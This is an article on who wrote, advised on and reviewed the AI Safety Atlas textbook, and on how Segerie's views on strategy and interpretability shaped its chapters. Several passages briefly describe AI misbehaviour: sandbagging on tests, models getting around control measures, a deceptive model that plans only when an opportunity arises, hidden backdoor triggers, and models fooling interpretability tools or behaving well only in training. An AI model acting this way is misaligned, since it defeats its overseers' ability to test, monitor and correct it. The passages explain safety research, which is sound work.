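# The co-authors, advisers and reviewers of Markov Grey's AI Safety Atlas

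## Who is credited, and who wrote which chapter

The AI Safety Atlas is a free online textbook on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems. Its nine chapters begin with what current AI systems can do and end with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety), a non-profit in Paris, publishes the book. University courses, bootcamps and reading groups use it as their course text.

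Markov Grey is the primary author, but other people wrote or co-wrote several chapters. The front page, *AI Safety Atlas* by Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), lists four authors: Grey, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, Jeanne Salle and Charles Martinet. It then lists two advisers and a few helpers. Each chapter also has its own list of authors and a separate line of acknowledgements. A fifth author, Su Cizem, is credited on a rewritten chapter on governance.

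### From a course to a textbook

The book grew out of the Turing Seminar, an accredited course on AI safety at two French écoles normales supérieures, ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay. Its authors described this origin in a 2024 funding appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. Segerie had by then taught the seminar three times, and about a hundred master's students in machine learning had enrolled the year before. The syllabus loosely followed AI Safety Fundamentals, a BlueDot Impact course that gives students a long list of papers and blog posts to read. Students complained that to understand one post they usually had to read several others.

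Grey encountered the same problem as a student. In 2022, while taking AI Safety Fundamentals, he wrote a one-page summary of each paper and post on the syllabus, and other groups began sharing the document. He had noticed that about half the participants left by the fourth week and groups of ten or twelve often finished with two or three. The authors call these summaries one of the initial sparks for the book.

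Participants in ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good), a series of AI safety bootcamps, received early drafts in France and Germany in 2023. According to the authors, 90% of the participants preferred the draft to BlueDot's materials. They don't say how many people responded, and Segerie had taught at six of these bootcamps, so the figure is weak evidence of quality, though it does show that a usable text existed in 2023. At least one chapter also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum under an older series title. *AI Safety 101 : Reward Misspecification* opens with the same overview as the Atlas chapter on specification.

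The 2024 appeal lists Segerie, Salle and Grey as the book's authors. They had worked for seven or eight months without funding, thought the book was about half finished, and wanted six months to complete it. They planned ten chapters. The only one that was later dropped was on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means to be a decision-making agent. The chapters on evaluations and governance came last in the plan but later moved to the middle of the book.

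Ryan Kidd, a regrantor on Manifund who decides how to spend a budget the platform gives him, answered the appeal with the minimum the project needed. The money was to pay for Grey's time. Kidd wanted full-time work to start at once, and Grey could not start until he had six months of funding confirmed. Kidd backed the project partly on the reputation of Segerie, whose posts on AI safety research had impressed him. He did not know Grey well, which slightly lowered his confidence in the quality of the book, but he was reassured by Segerie's strong recommendation and by the chapters Grey had already produced, which he thought were good.

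He also thought Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, was relatively unlikely to fund the book, but it did. In a second appeal on Manifund, in 2025, the team attributed its first six months of funding to Kidd's regrant and Open Philanthropy. The book's front page lists only Open Philanthropy as a funder, omitting Kidd's regrant, which let Grey begin.

Grey later reported in the discussion under the first appeal that the team had built a website. The writers would draft in Google Docs, take line-by-line comments there, and export the text to the site. Segerie added that the book had "a much better name now", the AI Safety Atlas. Kidd had written that a continually updated textbook would eventually need a permanent home, and CeSIA, which Segerie directs, took on that role.

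### The authors and their roles

The team's 2025 appeal on Manifund lists Grey as the primary author and project developer, who works on the research, writing, website and videos. Segerie, as executive director of CeSIA, leads "organization, scientific direction and coordination". Salle and Martinet are listed as contributing authors.

The team had one full-time member, who handled both the text and the technical infrastructure. The appeal does not name this person, but the job it describes is Grey's. The budget shows how much the project depended on one person. The smallest request, €47,000 for six months, would fund one full-time developer and little else. With €94,000 for a year, the project would still have one full-time contributor and some volunteers. The team expected to pay contractors only if it raised at least €134,000.

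Grey's background was more in explaining AI safety than in researching it. He had been a fellow at AI Safety Info, a question-and-answer site founded by the science communicator Rob Miles, where he wrote explanations of dozens of concepts and helped build a chatbot that retrieves them. He also wrote scripts on AI safety for the YouTube channel Rational Animations, and had earlier worked in software development and cyber security. He had been in five AI Safety Fundamentals groups, some as a student and some as a facilitator. He is a co-founder of Equilibria Network and its chief technology officer.

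By 2024, Segerie had taught more than 200 students about AI safety. He had also written a widely read critique of interpretability research and a compendium of problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. The Atlas has a chapter on interpretability, and its chapter on specification covers RLHF and its limitations.

Salle taught the Turing Seminar at ENS Ulm and ran a weekly reading group on AI safety. At the time of the first appeal, she was a fellow of the Athena AI Alignment Fellowship, working on a project in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. Mechanistic interpretability is also the main subject of the one chapter she co-wrote.

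Martinet was head of policy at CeSIA and a research affiliate of an AI governance group at Oxford. He had previously been at GovAI, another AI governance research organisation. The 2024 appeal does not list him among the authors. Kidd advised the team at that point to bring in editors who knew AI strategy and governance, and another commenter agreed. Martinet's arrival fits that advice, although nobody involved gives it as the reason.

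### The bylines of version 1

The first version of the nine chapters went online in 2024 and early 2025. The site lists the date each chapter was last updated, which suggests a rough order of completion, though any of them may have existed in draft much earlier.

The two chapters with the oldest dates cover core technical problems. Grey and Segerie's *Chapter 06*, on specification, is dated 1 December 2023 and covers the difficulty of telling an AI system what people want from it. Grey's *Chapter 07*, on generalization, is dated 13 December 2023 and explains how a system can carry its skills into a new situation while pursuing a goal that nobody intended. It is the shortest chapter and the only one with Grey as sole author.

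Segerie's *Chapter 03*, on strategies for reducing the risks, came next, in May 2024. Grey and Segerie's *Chapter 08*, on scalable oversight (the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can no longer check directly), followed in July. The remaining five are dated within eleven weeks of one another. Salle and Segerie's *Interpretability* is dated 1 November 2024, and Grey and Segerie's two opening chapters, *Chapter 01* on capabilities and *Chapter 02* on risks, are both dated 20 November. Martinet's *Chapter 04*, on governance, followed in December, and Grey and Segerie's *Chapter 05*, on evaluations, in January 2025.

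| Chapter | Byline in version 1 | Last updated | Core reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities | Grey and Segerie | 20 November 2024 | 94 min |
| 2. Risks | Grey and Segerie | 20 November 2024 | 122 min |
| 3. Strategies | Segerie | 1 May 2024 | 62 min |
| 4. Governance | Martinet | 10 December 2024 | 119 min |
| 5. Evaluations | Grey and Segerie | 15 January 2025 | 132 min |
| 6. Specification | Grey and Segerie | 1 December 2023 | 59 min |
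| 7. Generalization | Grey | 13 December 2023 | 35 min |
| 8. Scalable Oversight | Grey and Segerie | 1 July 2024 | 85 min |
| 9. Interpretability | Salle and Segerie | 1 November 2024 | 56 min |

Segerie, the director, is on the bylines of seven chapters, and Grey, the primary author, is on six. They share five, and Grey is listed first on all of them. The site's reading times give a cruder measure, by length. The nine chapters total 764 minutes without appendices. Chapters with Segerie on the byline make up about 80% of that and chapters with Grey about 69%, with the five shared chapters counted in both figures.

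This is consistent with the description of Grey as primary author. A byline doesn't distinguish someone who drafted a whole chapter from someone who planned it, corrected it and supplied two sections. Segerie's official role is scientific direction, which can earn a director a byline on many chapters. No chapter includes a statement of who wrote which part, so the division of labour in the five joint chapters has to be inferred from the order of names and the roles given in the appeal. Both suggest that Grey was the main writer. The three chapters with a single author are much easier to attribute.

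Grey is thanked in the acknowledgements of the three chapters he did not write, and Segerie in those of the two he did not write. They are the only people named in every chapter, whether as author or in the acknowledgements. Salle has a byline on one chapter and is thanked in seven others, so her name is missing only from the governance chapter. The acknowledgements do not specify what she did for those seven.

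In the 2025 appeal on Manifund, the team describes software, partly run by AI, that contributed to the text by analysing hundreds of papers, blog posts and podcast transcripts at once. They had used it for the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter, and they present it as a way to keep up with the literature. It is unclear how much of the wording the software produced. The team reported that readers rated its newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average, against 3.7 for older ones, and credited both the writers' growing experience and the new method.

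### What changed in version 2

The governance chapter's byline changed considerably when the chapters were rewritten. Martinet wrote the first version alone and thanked Grey, Segerie and Léo Karoubi. The second version, *Chapter 4*, is by Martinet, Grey and Su Cizem, who all give CeSIA as their affiliation. They again thank Segerie and Karoubi, and also thank Ines Belhadj.

Martinet's name still comes first, and some of the older text survives. The new chapter opens with the same quotation from the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk that 28 countries and the European Union signed in 2023. The next sentences, on AI systems that beat Go champions and discover antibiotics, are almost identical to those in version 1, as is the paragraph that limits the chapter to large-scale risks from the most advanced models. Much of what follows is rewritten, with more headings and far more references,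 including work from 2025. Readers can check whether a particular argument in the new version is Martinet's by looking for it in the earlier chapter. Any of the three people in the byline could have written the sentences that appear only in version 2.

The risks chapter had a similar rewrite, but its byline didn't change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) is the chapter reissued as a paper, with a new introduction and a different arrangement. For instance, version 1 listed biological weapons and cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities of AI systems, while the paper puts them under misuse, the harm people do with AI on purpose. Both men were already on the byline, so readers can't tell from it who did the rewriting. The governance byline changed because Grey had not been on it before.

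More changes of this kind were likely if the team carried out its plans. For its smallest funding request in 2025, it promised substantial updates to four chapters: strategies, specification, generalization and interpretability. It estimated 20 hours or more of work per section, with three to five sections per chapter. Only Grey had the time for this, and he was not credited on two of the four chapters. If he rewrote those two as extensively as the team planned, he would have as good a claim to be credited there with Segerie and Salle as he had to be credited with Martinet.

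The book now has its own web address. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), a directory entry last edited in July 2026, lists the project as active. The version 1 bylines are best read as a record of who had written what by January 2025.

### The recommended citation

The front page gives the book's citation as "Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie et al. 2024". The wording matters because credit was one of the authors' reasons for building a website. In their 2024 appeal on Manifund, they complain that AI safety has too little distillation, which means turning scattered research into clear and connected explanations. They suggest this is partly because researchers get fewer citations and less prestige for explaining results than for producing them. They wanted to make something more formal than a series of blog posts, so that other writers could cite it and it would earn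 academic credit.

There is a fair case for naming Grey and Segerie. They are jointly responsible for five of the nine chapters, close to two thirds of the book by reading time, and had some part in all the others. The order of their names has also changed to reflect the work. In its authors' section, the 2024 appeal introduces Segerie first and Grey last, while the finished site lists Grey, who had worked on it full time, first.

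The recommended citation form disadvantages Martinet most. His governance chapter is the third longest in the book, at about 16% of the total reading time, and in version 1 he wrote it alone. Citing it in the recommended form names two people whom Martinet only thanks, and leaves Martinet himself under "et al." The form also hides Salle's share of the interpretability chapter, and lists Grey first for a strategies chapter that Segerie wrote alone. Citing the individual chapter with its own byline avoids all three problems. The year in the recommended form is also approximate, since the chapters are dated from December 2023 to January 2025.

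Two chapters were also published as research papers, with even fewer people credited. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reissued the evaluations chapter with its introduction nearly unchanged, and a few months later Grey and Segerie did the same with the risks chapter. Each paper gives Grey as the contact and has a note on its first page that it belongs to a larger work called the AI Safety Atlas. Neither title page mentions Salle or Martinet. This is accurate, since both papers come from chapters that Grey and Segerie had signed together from the start, but many researchers will meet the Atlas through these papers and could easily take it for a book by two people.

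A governance paper would correct that impression. The working draft of the second governance chapter has empty fields at the top for a paper title, subtitle and abstract, so the team seems to have at least considered writing one. If the paper kept the chapter's byline, its authors would be Martinet, Grey and Cizem.

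## How drafts were reviewed and corrected

The team drafted the Atlas in Google Docs and kept those documents as the master copy. In notes for contributors on GitHub, a site for sharing code, Grey and colleagues ask people to make every change in the Google Docs, and a script then copies the changes to the website. Grey wrote under the 2024 appeal on Manifund that this let commenters work closely on a draft while students saw only a clean page. However, the comments stay in the documents, so readers of the website can't tell who asked for a change or why.

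*Governance* by Martinet, Grey and Cizem is the working draft for version 2 of the governance chapter. It opens with labelled fields for the authors, their affiliations and the people they want to thank, so the acknowledgements are whatever names the writers typed there. The text still has small mistakes. A sentence about making computer chips appears twice in a row, "and" is misspelled as "anc", and two source links break off after a couple of letters.

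The team also showed drafts to people outside its courses. Segerie posted his strategies chapter as *AI Safety Strategies Landscape* (2024) on the forum LessWrong, where he writes under his first name, Charbel-Raphaël. He wrote that he was "pretty satisfied" with the document and asked readers to tell him of any major blind spot. In the only comment, a reader disputed his remark that research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) needs more unity, arguing that it is better to try many approaches at once while so much is still uncertain.

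A reader made a more useful correction to an early draft of the specification chapter, which also went online. The draft described Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it, in terms of an AI system trying to get as much reward as possible. The reader replied that this was ambiguous or wrong, because reward shapes what a system learns but is not necessarily the system's goal. The reader proposed two replacement sentences, and the draft now has them almost word for word.

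### Feedback forms and ratings

Corrections also came from students. Camille Berger, who co-led the Turing Seminar while the team was developing the book, wrote under the 2025 Manifund appeal that Segerie sought feedback from students and revised the text in response. Some courses sent feedback forms, and the team planned to put a form at the end of every chapter. Salle and Segerie's interpretability chapter has a feedback link at the top.

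On the forms, readers rate the text overall, its individual sections and the clarity of the writing. They also report how well they understood the material and what they would improve. Newer chapters averaged 4.2 out of 5 on these forms, and older ones 3.7. The team aimed for 4.5 on both understanding and how likely readers were to recommend the text. Students asked for more links between concepts, fuller coverage and more diagrams, while people running courses wanted better material for leading discussions.

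These figures are the project's own, and the team doesn't give the number of responses or say which chapters it counts as new. They are also poor evidence of accuracy, because a student new to AI safety usually can't tell whether a chapter describes an experiment correctly. The forms are better suited to finding confusing passages, and the team used them to identify weak sections.

The project's other figure is that 90% of ML4Good participants preferred the draft to BlueDot's materials. This test was not independent either, because CeSIA describes creating the ML4Good bootcamps as the start of its own work. The participants were also comparing one continuous text with a collection of links. The 2024 appeal also says that students offered this choice overwhelmingly pick the single text, so the 90% may reflect the format as much as the quality of the writing.

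### Error reports

The team publicly lists corrections only for audio. Several chapters have an AI-generated audio version, with a list of known errors below it, many with timestamps, and an email address for reporting more. The writers can fix mistakes in the written text through the Google Doc without leaving a note on the page.

The audio lists show that somebody listened closely. In Grey and Segerie's *Specification* (2023), the checker notes that the audio presents a cleaning robot as a real experiment when it is only a hypothetical example, and also corrects an overly favourable account of an alternative to RLHF. In Grey and Segerie's *Scalable Oversight* (2024), the checker complains that the audio explains sandwiching extremely poorly. Sandwiching tests oversight on a model that knows more than the people supervising it but less than the experts who check the result. In Grey's *Generalization*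 (2023), the checker finds the audio "a bit superficial" but not explicitly false.

The list in Martinet's *Governance* (2024) includes a note that the Trump administration revoked the US executive order on AI. That happened in January 2025, so somebody edited the page after its "last updated" date of 10 December 2024.

One correction is questionable. The list in Grey and Segerie's *Evaluations* (2025) has a note on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. According to the note, this behaviour comes from the AI itself and developers do not build it in. But the chapter's introduction mentions research showing that people can make a model underperform on selected tests, so the note leaves out one of the two ways sandbagging can happen.

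### Vincent Corruble and Fabien Roger

The book's two advisers may have been its most expert readers. The role of one of them, Vincent Corruble, seems to have shrunk between the two funding appeals. In 2024 the authors wrote that he had offered to proofread everything, and Ryan Kidd, whose grant got the project started, called him the "proposed editor". In 2025 the team listed him as a project adviser.

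Corruble teaches at Sorbonne University in Paris. Kidd describes him as an associate professor, while the 2025 appeal lists him as a professor. He is also a research fellow at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Kidd didn't know him well but thought these positions showed he had the expertise to oversee the computer science in the book. Segerie also helped support a project that Corruble co-led, *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (2025), a report for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI).

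Corruble is a friend of Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded CHAI, and thought Russell might write a foreword for the completed book. No such foreword has appeared on the book's site, where the front page opens with a short introduction and a quotation from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Corruble had also offered to introduce the team to a scientific editor specialising in machine learning, but the credits list nobody in that role.

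Corruble appears in the acknowledgements of two of the nine chapters in version 1, Grey and Segerie's *Capabilities* (2024) and *Risks* (2024), which are the first two in the book. The credits don't support the idea that he proofread the whole book. He may have started at the beginning and stopped there, or the authors may have wanted his opinion mainly on the general chapters. He may also have read others without being thanked, but the authors usually remembered to thank people, and they thanked Jeanne Salle in seven chapters.

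Fabien Roger, the scientific adviser, had worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and was at the AI company Anthropic by the time of the 2025 appeal. The authors thank him only in the evaluations chapter. He was well placed to comment on it. One of the three kinds of test it covers is the control evaluation, which checks whether safety measures still work when a model tries to get around them, and Redwood did much to develop that approach.

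### The people thanked on each chapter

On the site's home page, Grey and colleagues describe the content as "improved by researchers and educators worldwide". The main public evidence for this is the acknowledgements, which vary widely in length, with eighteen names in Segerie's *Strategies* (2024) and one in the interpretability chapter.

| Chapter | People thanked | Not counting the four original authors | Adviser thanked |
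|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities | 13 | 11 | Corruble |
| 2. Risks | 10 | 8 | Corruble |
| 3. Strategies | 18 | 15 | None |
| 4. Governance | 3 | 1 | None |
| 5. Evaluations | 6 | 5 | Roger |
| 6. Specification | 5 | 4 | None |
| 7. Generalization | 7 | 5 | None |
| 8. Scalable Oversight | 13 | 12 | None |
| 9. Interpretability | 1 | 0 | None |

The nine lists contain 37 different names besides the book's authors, and 23 of these occur only once. The lists don't give affiliations, and a few entries, such as "Martin" and "Flawn", are just a first name or an online handle. Some of the others can be identified from what they or CeSIA have written elsewhere.

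Several of the people thanked most often taught with the book or planned to, so they had a practical reason to find passages that would confuse a class. Berger is thanked in five chapters, more than anyone except Salle. Josh Thorsteinson, thanked in four, organised a course at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, according to CeSIA's *Impact*, a page of usage figures and testimonials. Alejandro Acelas, thanked in three, was planning to use material from the risks chapter in a machine learning bootcamp.

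Outside researchers include Corruble, Roger and Maxime Riché, an AI safety research engineer thanked on the evaluations chapter. The easiest CeSIA colleagues to identify are the other authors, particularly Salle and Martinet. Students are harder to identify, although the authors say that students read and commented on many drafts. Nicolas Guillard is named on four chapters, with no role given. Evander Hammer is named on two, and also on the front page with Thorsteinson, Jonathan Claybrough and Jérémy Andréoletti. Hammer suggested in a comment on the 2025 appeal that the Atlas team run its own courses, in a different style from BlueDot's, which he found a bit lengthy.

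Someone named in one of these lists may have found a serious factual error or said that a paragraph was hard to follow. Riché wrote that he had read the evaluations chapter, which matches his credit. Acelas wrote that he hadn't read the book in full, and his only published criticism concerns a talk. The number of names is also weak evidence of how well a chapter was checked, because one specialist reading carefully can improve a technical chapter more than a dozen people skimming it. Still, Grey is the only person thanked for the interpretability chapter, so there is no sign that a specialist from outside the team checked it.

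Some of the project's testimonials come from people who reviewed the book. Thirteen people commented on the 2025 appeal, nearly all with praise, and seven of them appear in the book's acknowledgements. Those seven include Thorsteinson and Riché, the two people CeSIA quotes by name on its impact page. They had helped to make the book, though they also knew it better than most readers, and their praise may well be deserved.

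### Advice from Kidd and Acelas

Kidd advised the team to bring in editors who knew AI strategy and governance, which he called critical parts of the book. A commenter, Loppukilpailija, agreed and also suggested setting aside time to collect detailed feedback from many experts and work it into the text. Grey later replied only that the team was "in talks with senior architects" about getting more people formally involved.

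The team took this advice only in part. Martinet, a governance specialist, joined as an author rather than a reviewer. His own chapter had very little visible outside review. Besides Grey and Segerie, the only people thanked in its two versions are Léo Karoubi and Ines Belhadj, and neither is credited as an editor. Many people commented on the strategies chapter, though it's unclear from the site whether any of them were experts in strategy.

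Acelas made the most specific criticism of the book's content, though he was responding to a video presentation of the risks chapter. He thought the talk overstated two results about biological weapons. He sent his thoughts to Segerie, who encouraged him to post them under the 2025 appeal.

One claim came from a study by Soice and colleagues. The talk said the study showed that language models had taken students through the complete process of ordering a deadly pathogen. Acelas objected that the models' plans contained many critical failures and would not have worked in real life, but added that such failures were becoming less common. The other claim was that 36 teams of students had managed to order the Spanish flu virus. Acelas pointed out that a world-renowned expert had advised the teams on getting past the suppliers' screening, and that anyone who received the material would still have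 to assemble the virus in a laboratory.

Both objections concern missing context, without which an audience will think that an untrained person could already do these things. Acelas still said he would rather have ML4Good show the talk than not, and that he probably couldn't have explained the risks better himself. Nobody from the team replied under his comment.

### The AI-assisted literature pipeline

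The team used AI-assisted software to survey the literature for the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter. The survey covered papers, blog posts, podcasts, reports from think tanks including RAND, and the materials of other AI safety courses.

As evidence that the system helped, the 2025 appeal quotes a student who liked the number of real-life examples and their citations. But citations help only if the sources contain what the chapter attributes to them. This matters especially for the evaluations chapter, which Grey and Segerie reissued in 2025 as a "systematic literature review". The appeal names the kinds of source the system searches but gives no rules for choosing among them.

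It also doesn't describe anyone checking the system's output against the original sources. The team did say that it had tried Google's NotebookLM for audio and found that the results still needed human review. For the text, it allowed 20 hours or more to update each section, including a literature review and the handling of reader feedback, and some of that time may have been spent on checking. The six people thanked on the evaluations chapter also did some reviewing, but there is no record of whether they looked up the citations.

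The team recognised that the AI assistance might prove inadequate. In that case, they expected either to cover far fewer topics or to ask for more money so that researchers and editors could do the work by hand.

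## Segerie's views in the strategies, interpretability and specification chapters

Comparing a chapter with what its authors published elsewhere can help show whose views it contains. Matching sentences are strong evidence, because two people rarely word a point the same way by accident. A shared argument or citation is weaker evidence, since colleagues read the same papers and discuss them. A shared subject such as RLHF proves very little, because any textbook on AI safety would cover it.

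The comparison is easiest for Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who has published separately on most of the subjects his chapters cover.

### The strategies post and chapter

Segerie's views are clearest in the strategies chapter. He is its only author, and he posted nearly the same text on LessWrong on 9 May 2024. The post, signed Charbel-Raphaël, begins with a note on how confident he is in it. He wrote it because alignment research didn't seem to have made any major breakthrough in the previous year, and he wanted to set down what he knew. He considers alignment only one class of strategy. For misuse and systemic risks (harms that arise when AI interacts with society as a whole), he thinks "we already have a pretty good idea of what could be done".

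Segerie's case is strongest on misuse. He wants companies to keep dangerous models on their own servers, let people use them only through a monitored online service, and check customers' identities, mainly because anyone who can download a model can strip out its safeguards with a few hundred euros of further training. He also gives the main objection, that this concentrates power in a few companies. He describes an alternative called defence acceleration, which means developing protective technology faster than the threats, for instance by using AI to find security flaws before attackers do. Deepfake models are already widely available, and he sees no purely technical fix for deepfakes, so he turns to laws and norms.

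He is much less convincing on systemic risks. Later in the same post he writes that they have no clear solutions, which is hard to reconcile with his opening note. His suggestions include a carbon tax and preventing a few powerful actors from controlling advanced AI, and he admits that both would be hard to achieve.

Segerie is pessimistic about current alignment methods and puts more hope in control, which means restricting and monitoring an AI system so that it can't cause a disaster even if it tries. He thinks this could work for systems around human level but probably not for far more intelligent ones.

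The Atlas chapter keeps almost all of this. It drops the personal note and replaces the post's placeholder links with references. The chapter's last section, CeSIA's *Conclusion*, is the post's conclusion without its first sentence. CeSIA's *AGI Safety*, the section on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, differs from the post in a few substantive ways. It omits the stop button from the control measures and adds monitoring an AI's persuasiveness to the advice on confining it.

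Segerie's chapter is dated 1 May 2024, eight days before the post, but it was edited later. The post calls Jan Leike the co-head of OpenAI's alignment team, while CeSIA's *ASI Safety*, the section on artificial superintelligence, calls him the former co-head. Leike left OpenAI in mid-May.

The reader who objected to Segerie's call for more unity in a comment on the post added that even failed approaches are useful to know about, much as unpublished negative results would be in other sciences. Segerie didn't reply.

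Some of the chapter is older than the post. In August 2023 Segerie had published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a long attack on interpretability research. He argued that it would be better to build AI systems that reason in plain English, so that people can read their reasoning, than to search inside them for hidden intentions. The chapter has a section on the same idea, with an almost word-for-word copy of one passage about cognitive emulation, the company Conjecture's plan to replace one large model with several weaker ones that "send messages written in plain English to each other".

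The chapter leaves out Segerie's opinion of the plan and only links to "some caveats and technical details". In the essay, he expected cognitive emulation to be an engineering nightmare and doubted that anyone would ever use it.

He toned down other opinions too, so the chapter conveys his position but not how strongly he held it. In the essay he called monitoring written reasoning "way easier" than examining a model's internals, while in the chapter he wrote that it "could potentially be simpler". Both texts draw on a set of hypotheses by Fabien Roger, one of the book's two advisers, about whether the first very capable AI systems will have to reason in readable text. Roger gave them a 20% chance of being true and Segerie about 60%, but the chapter gives neither figure. In the essay Segerie wanted to wait a couple of decades before reconsidering whether to build and align AGI, while in the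 chapter he suggests it could be better to wait a few years before building superintelligence.

### The essay against interpretability

Segerie started with a list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI, compiled by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and rejected most of them. He objected that whatever people hope to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He thought that if a company discovered its language model was deceiving people, it would most likely have found out by ordinary prompting.

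The main reason researchers gave for interpretability research was to detect deception, which Segerie thought was out of reach. He took part of his argument from the researcher Evan Hubinger, who said that a deceptive model might not be planning to deceive anyone when someone inspects it, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model might start planning only when an opportunity arose, so there might be nothing to find beforehand.

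He was equally doubtful about enumerative safety, the idea of listing every feature inside a model and checking for dangerous ones. A feature is roughly a pattern of internal activity that stands for a concept. If a researcher finds one that responds to guns, the model might be dangerous, or it might just be good at recognising guns. Segerie argued that the properties to worry about, such as the ability to hack or manipulate, belong to the behaviour of the whole system.

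He also thought that interpretability could do harm by helping companies build more powerful models and by giving people a false sense of control. In his view, it was also absorbing too many newcomers. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. He admitted that he had steered too many students towards it. The best use he could find for it was outreach, because students liked it.

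Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought this was the wrong way to judge basic research. He wrote that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of neural networks. In the comments under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie answered that the same argument could be used to defend any research direction. Ngo replied that Segerie had only asserted that his alternatives were better. Segerie conceded that he hadn't made the positive case for governance and coordination, and said he hoped to do so in another post. The strategies post makes part of that case, though he doesn't present it as a sequel.

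Segerie objected that interpretability can also help make models more capable, and that training a model against an interpretability tool may teach it to fool the tool. Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, pointed out that both objections apply to any technique for building aligned models, so if Segerie accepted them, he should have written against alignment research in general. Shah's point is hard to answer, and Segerie had partly conceded it in his essay by noting that some of his points were not specific to interpretability.

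Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, was closer to Segerie's side. He thought that mechanistic interpretability would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. He suggested that researchers should be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain about 90% of what training had put there. He estimated that the full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 200,000 pages. Existing explanations fell far short, even for parts that researchers had chosen for being easy. He was more hopeful about methods that start from a model's high-level concepts.

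A later reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, accepts that a complete account of a model would probably take too much effort but denies that anyone needs one. Engineers can check whether a bridge is stable without tracking every crystal in the steel. If neural networks also separate into large and small scales, then deception, as a high-level behaviour, might take little effort to look for. The writer considers this plausible but doesn't put its chance above 50%. That is enough to refute the claim that interpretability can't work, but it leaves open Segerie's main claim, that other work deserved priority.

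Segerie graded the essay claim by claim around the start of 2025. He was still happy to have written it but thought he had been too confident in places. Sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into more readable features, had worked much better than he expected. He still doubted that they could show that a model was safe. The features could reconstruct only about 65% of the variation in the activity, and if a model had a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, researchers who never set it off might see no sign of it. He credited Roger with raising these points. He also accepted that he should have given more weight to the value of simply understanding models better, which was close to Ngo's original objection.

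More recent evidence fits this mixed verdict. According to *The Story So Far*, an account of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, maps of a model's features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection. Researchers gave up hope of finding a single technique that would explain everything, though the field is starting to feel exciting again.

### What the interpretability chapter keeps

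The chapter by Salle and Segerie is dated November 2024, after the essay but before Segerie's review of it. Most of its opening section, CeSIA's *What is Interpretability?*, is sympathetic to the field. The section draws reasons for doing interpretability work from Nanda's list, which Segerie had attacked. It then describes four possible end goals, three of which also appear in the essay with the same names and in the same order.

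The essay and the chapter also explain the goals in similar ways. One of the three goals is relaxed adversarial training, which tests a model by altering its internal state directly instead of searching for inputs that make it misbehave. Both texts explain this by contrasting "adversarial latent vectors" with ordinary inputs. But Segerie's essay follows each goal with objections, while most of the chapter's objections come at the end.

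Those doubts are in CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability*, a list of four short points. All four match claims in the essay but are worded more mildly. The table compares the essay's main claims with the chapter and with Segerie's later opinion.

| Claim in the 2023 essay | In the chapter | Segerie's view around early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Other methods usually work better | Kept, as "can be more effective" | Basically right, but this may change |
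| Listing features won't show that a model is safe | Kept | Still doubtful, but less sure that listing them is impossible |
| Success could make AI more capable and so more dangerous | Kept | Probably wrong |
| Interpretability is a poor guide to future systems | Given as something "some hope" it can do | Right |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | Not in the list of criticisms | Slightly too strong |
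| Too many junior researchers work on it | Not in the list of criticisms | Still wants more variety |

The chapter softens Segerie's scepticism and leaves out the most important part of the essay, which was about deception. It keeps a warning about capabilities that Segerie decided a few months later was probably wrong. The list of criticisms has no references, so students can't tell that one of the chapter's authors had made these arguments at length, or that well-known researchers had answered them.

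The overlap is strong evidence that the essay influenced the chapter. It is weaker evidence that Segerie wrote those pages, because Salle, who is listed first, could have worked from his essay. Salle had also done interpretability research, so some of the milder tone may be hers.

Salle and Segerie had earlier written an introduction to interpretability for vision models, networks that process images. Some of that material is still in the Atlas. The chapter recommends that readers know about convolutional neural networks, a type widely used for images, and provides an introductory video. One of its examples is a model that seemed to diagnose chest X-rays well but was relying on marks left by the scanning equipment. On the book's front page, Grey and colleagues list feature visualization, which produces pictures of what a part of a network responds to, among the chapter's methods. In his essay,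 Segerie had called such pictures pretty and asked whether they were useful.

These shared subjects don't show that Salle and Segerie reused the older text. The chapter also covers much that a text on vision would not need, including transformers (the type of network behind language models) and ways of steering a language model by changing its internal activity.

### RLHF and the specification chapter

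Segerie was one of many co-authors of *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 paper led by Stephen Casper. The paper sorts the problems with RLHF by the stage at which they arise. First, people compare a model's answers, and they may be careless, disagree with one another or miss mistakes in work too hard for them to judge. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. It can learn them wrongly, and a single score can't represent people who want different things. Finally, developers train the original model to score well. It may exploit errors in the reward model, or behave well in training and badly once people start using it.

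The paper also separates problems that developers could reduce by doing RLHF better from those that need a different approach. If people can't tell whether an answer is correct, for example, collecting more of their feedback won't solve the problem.

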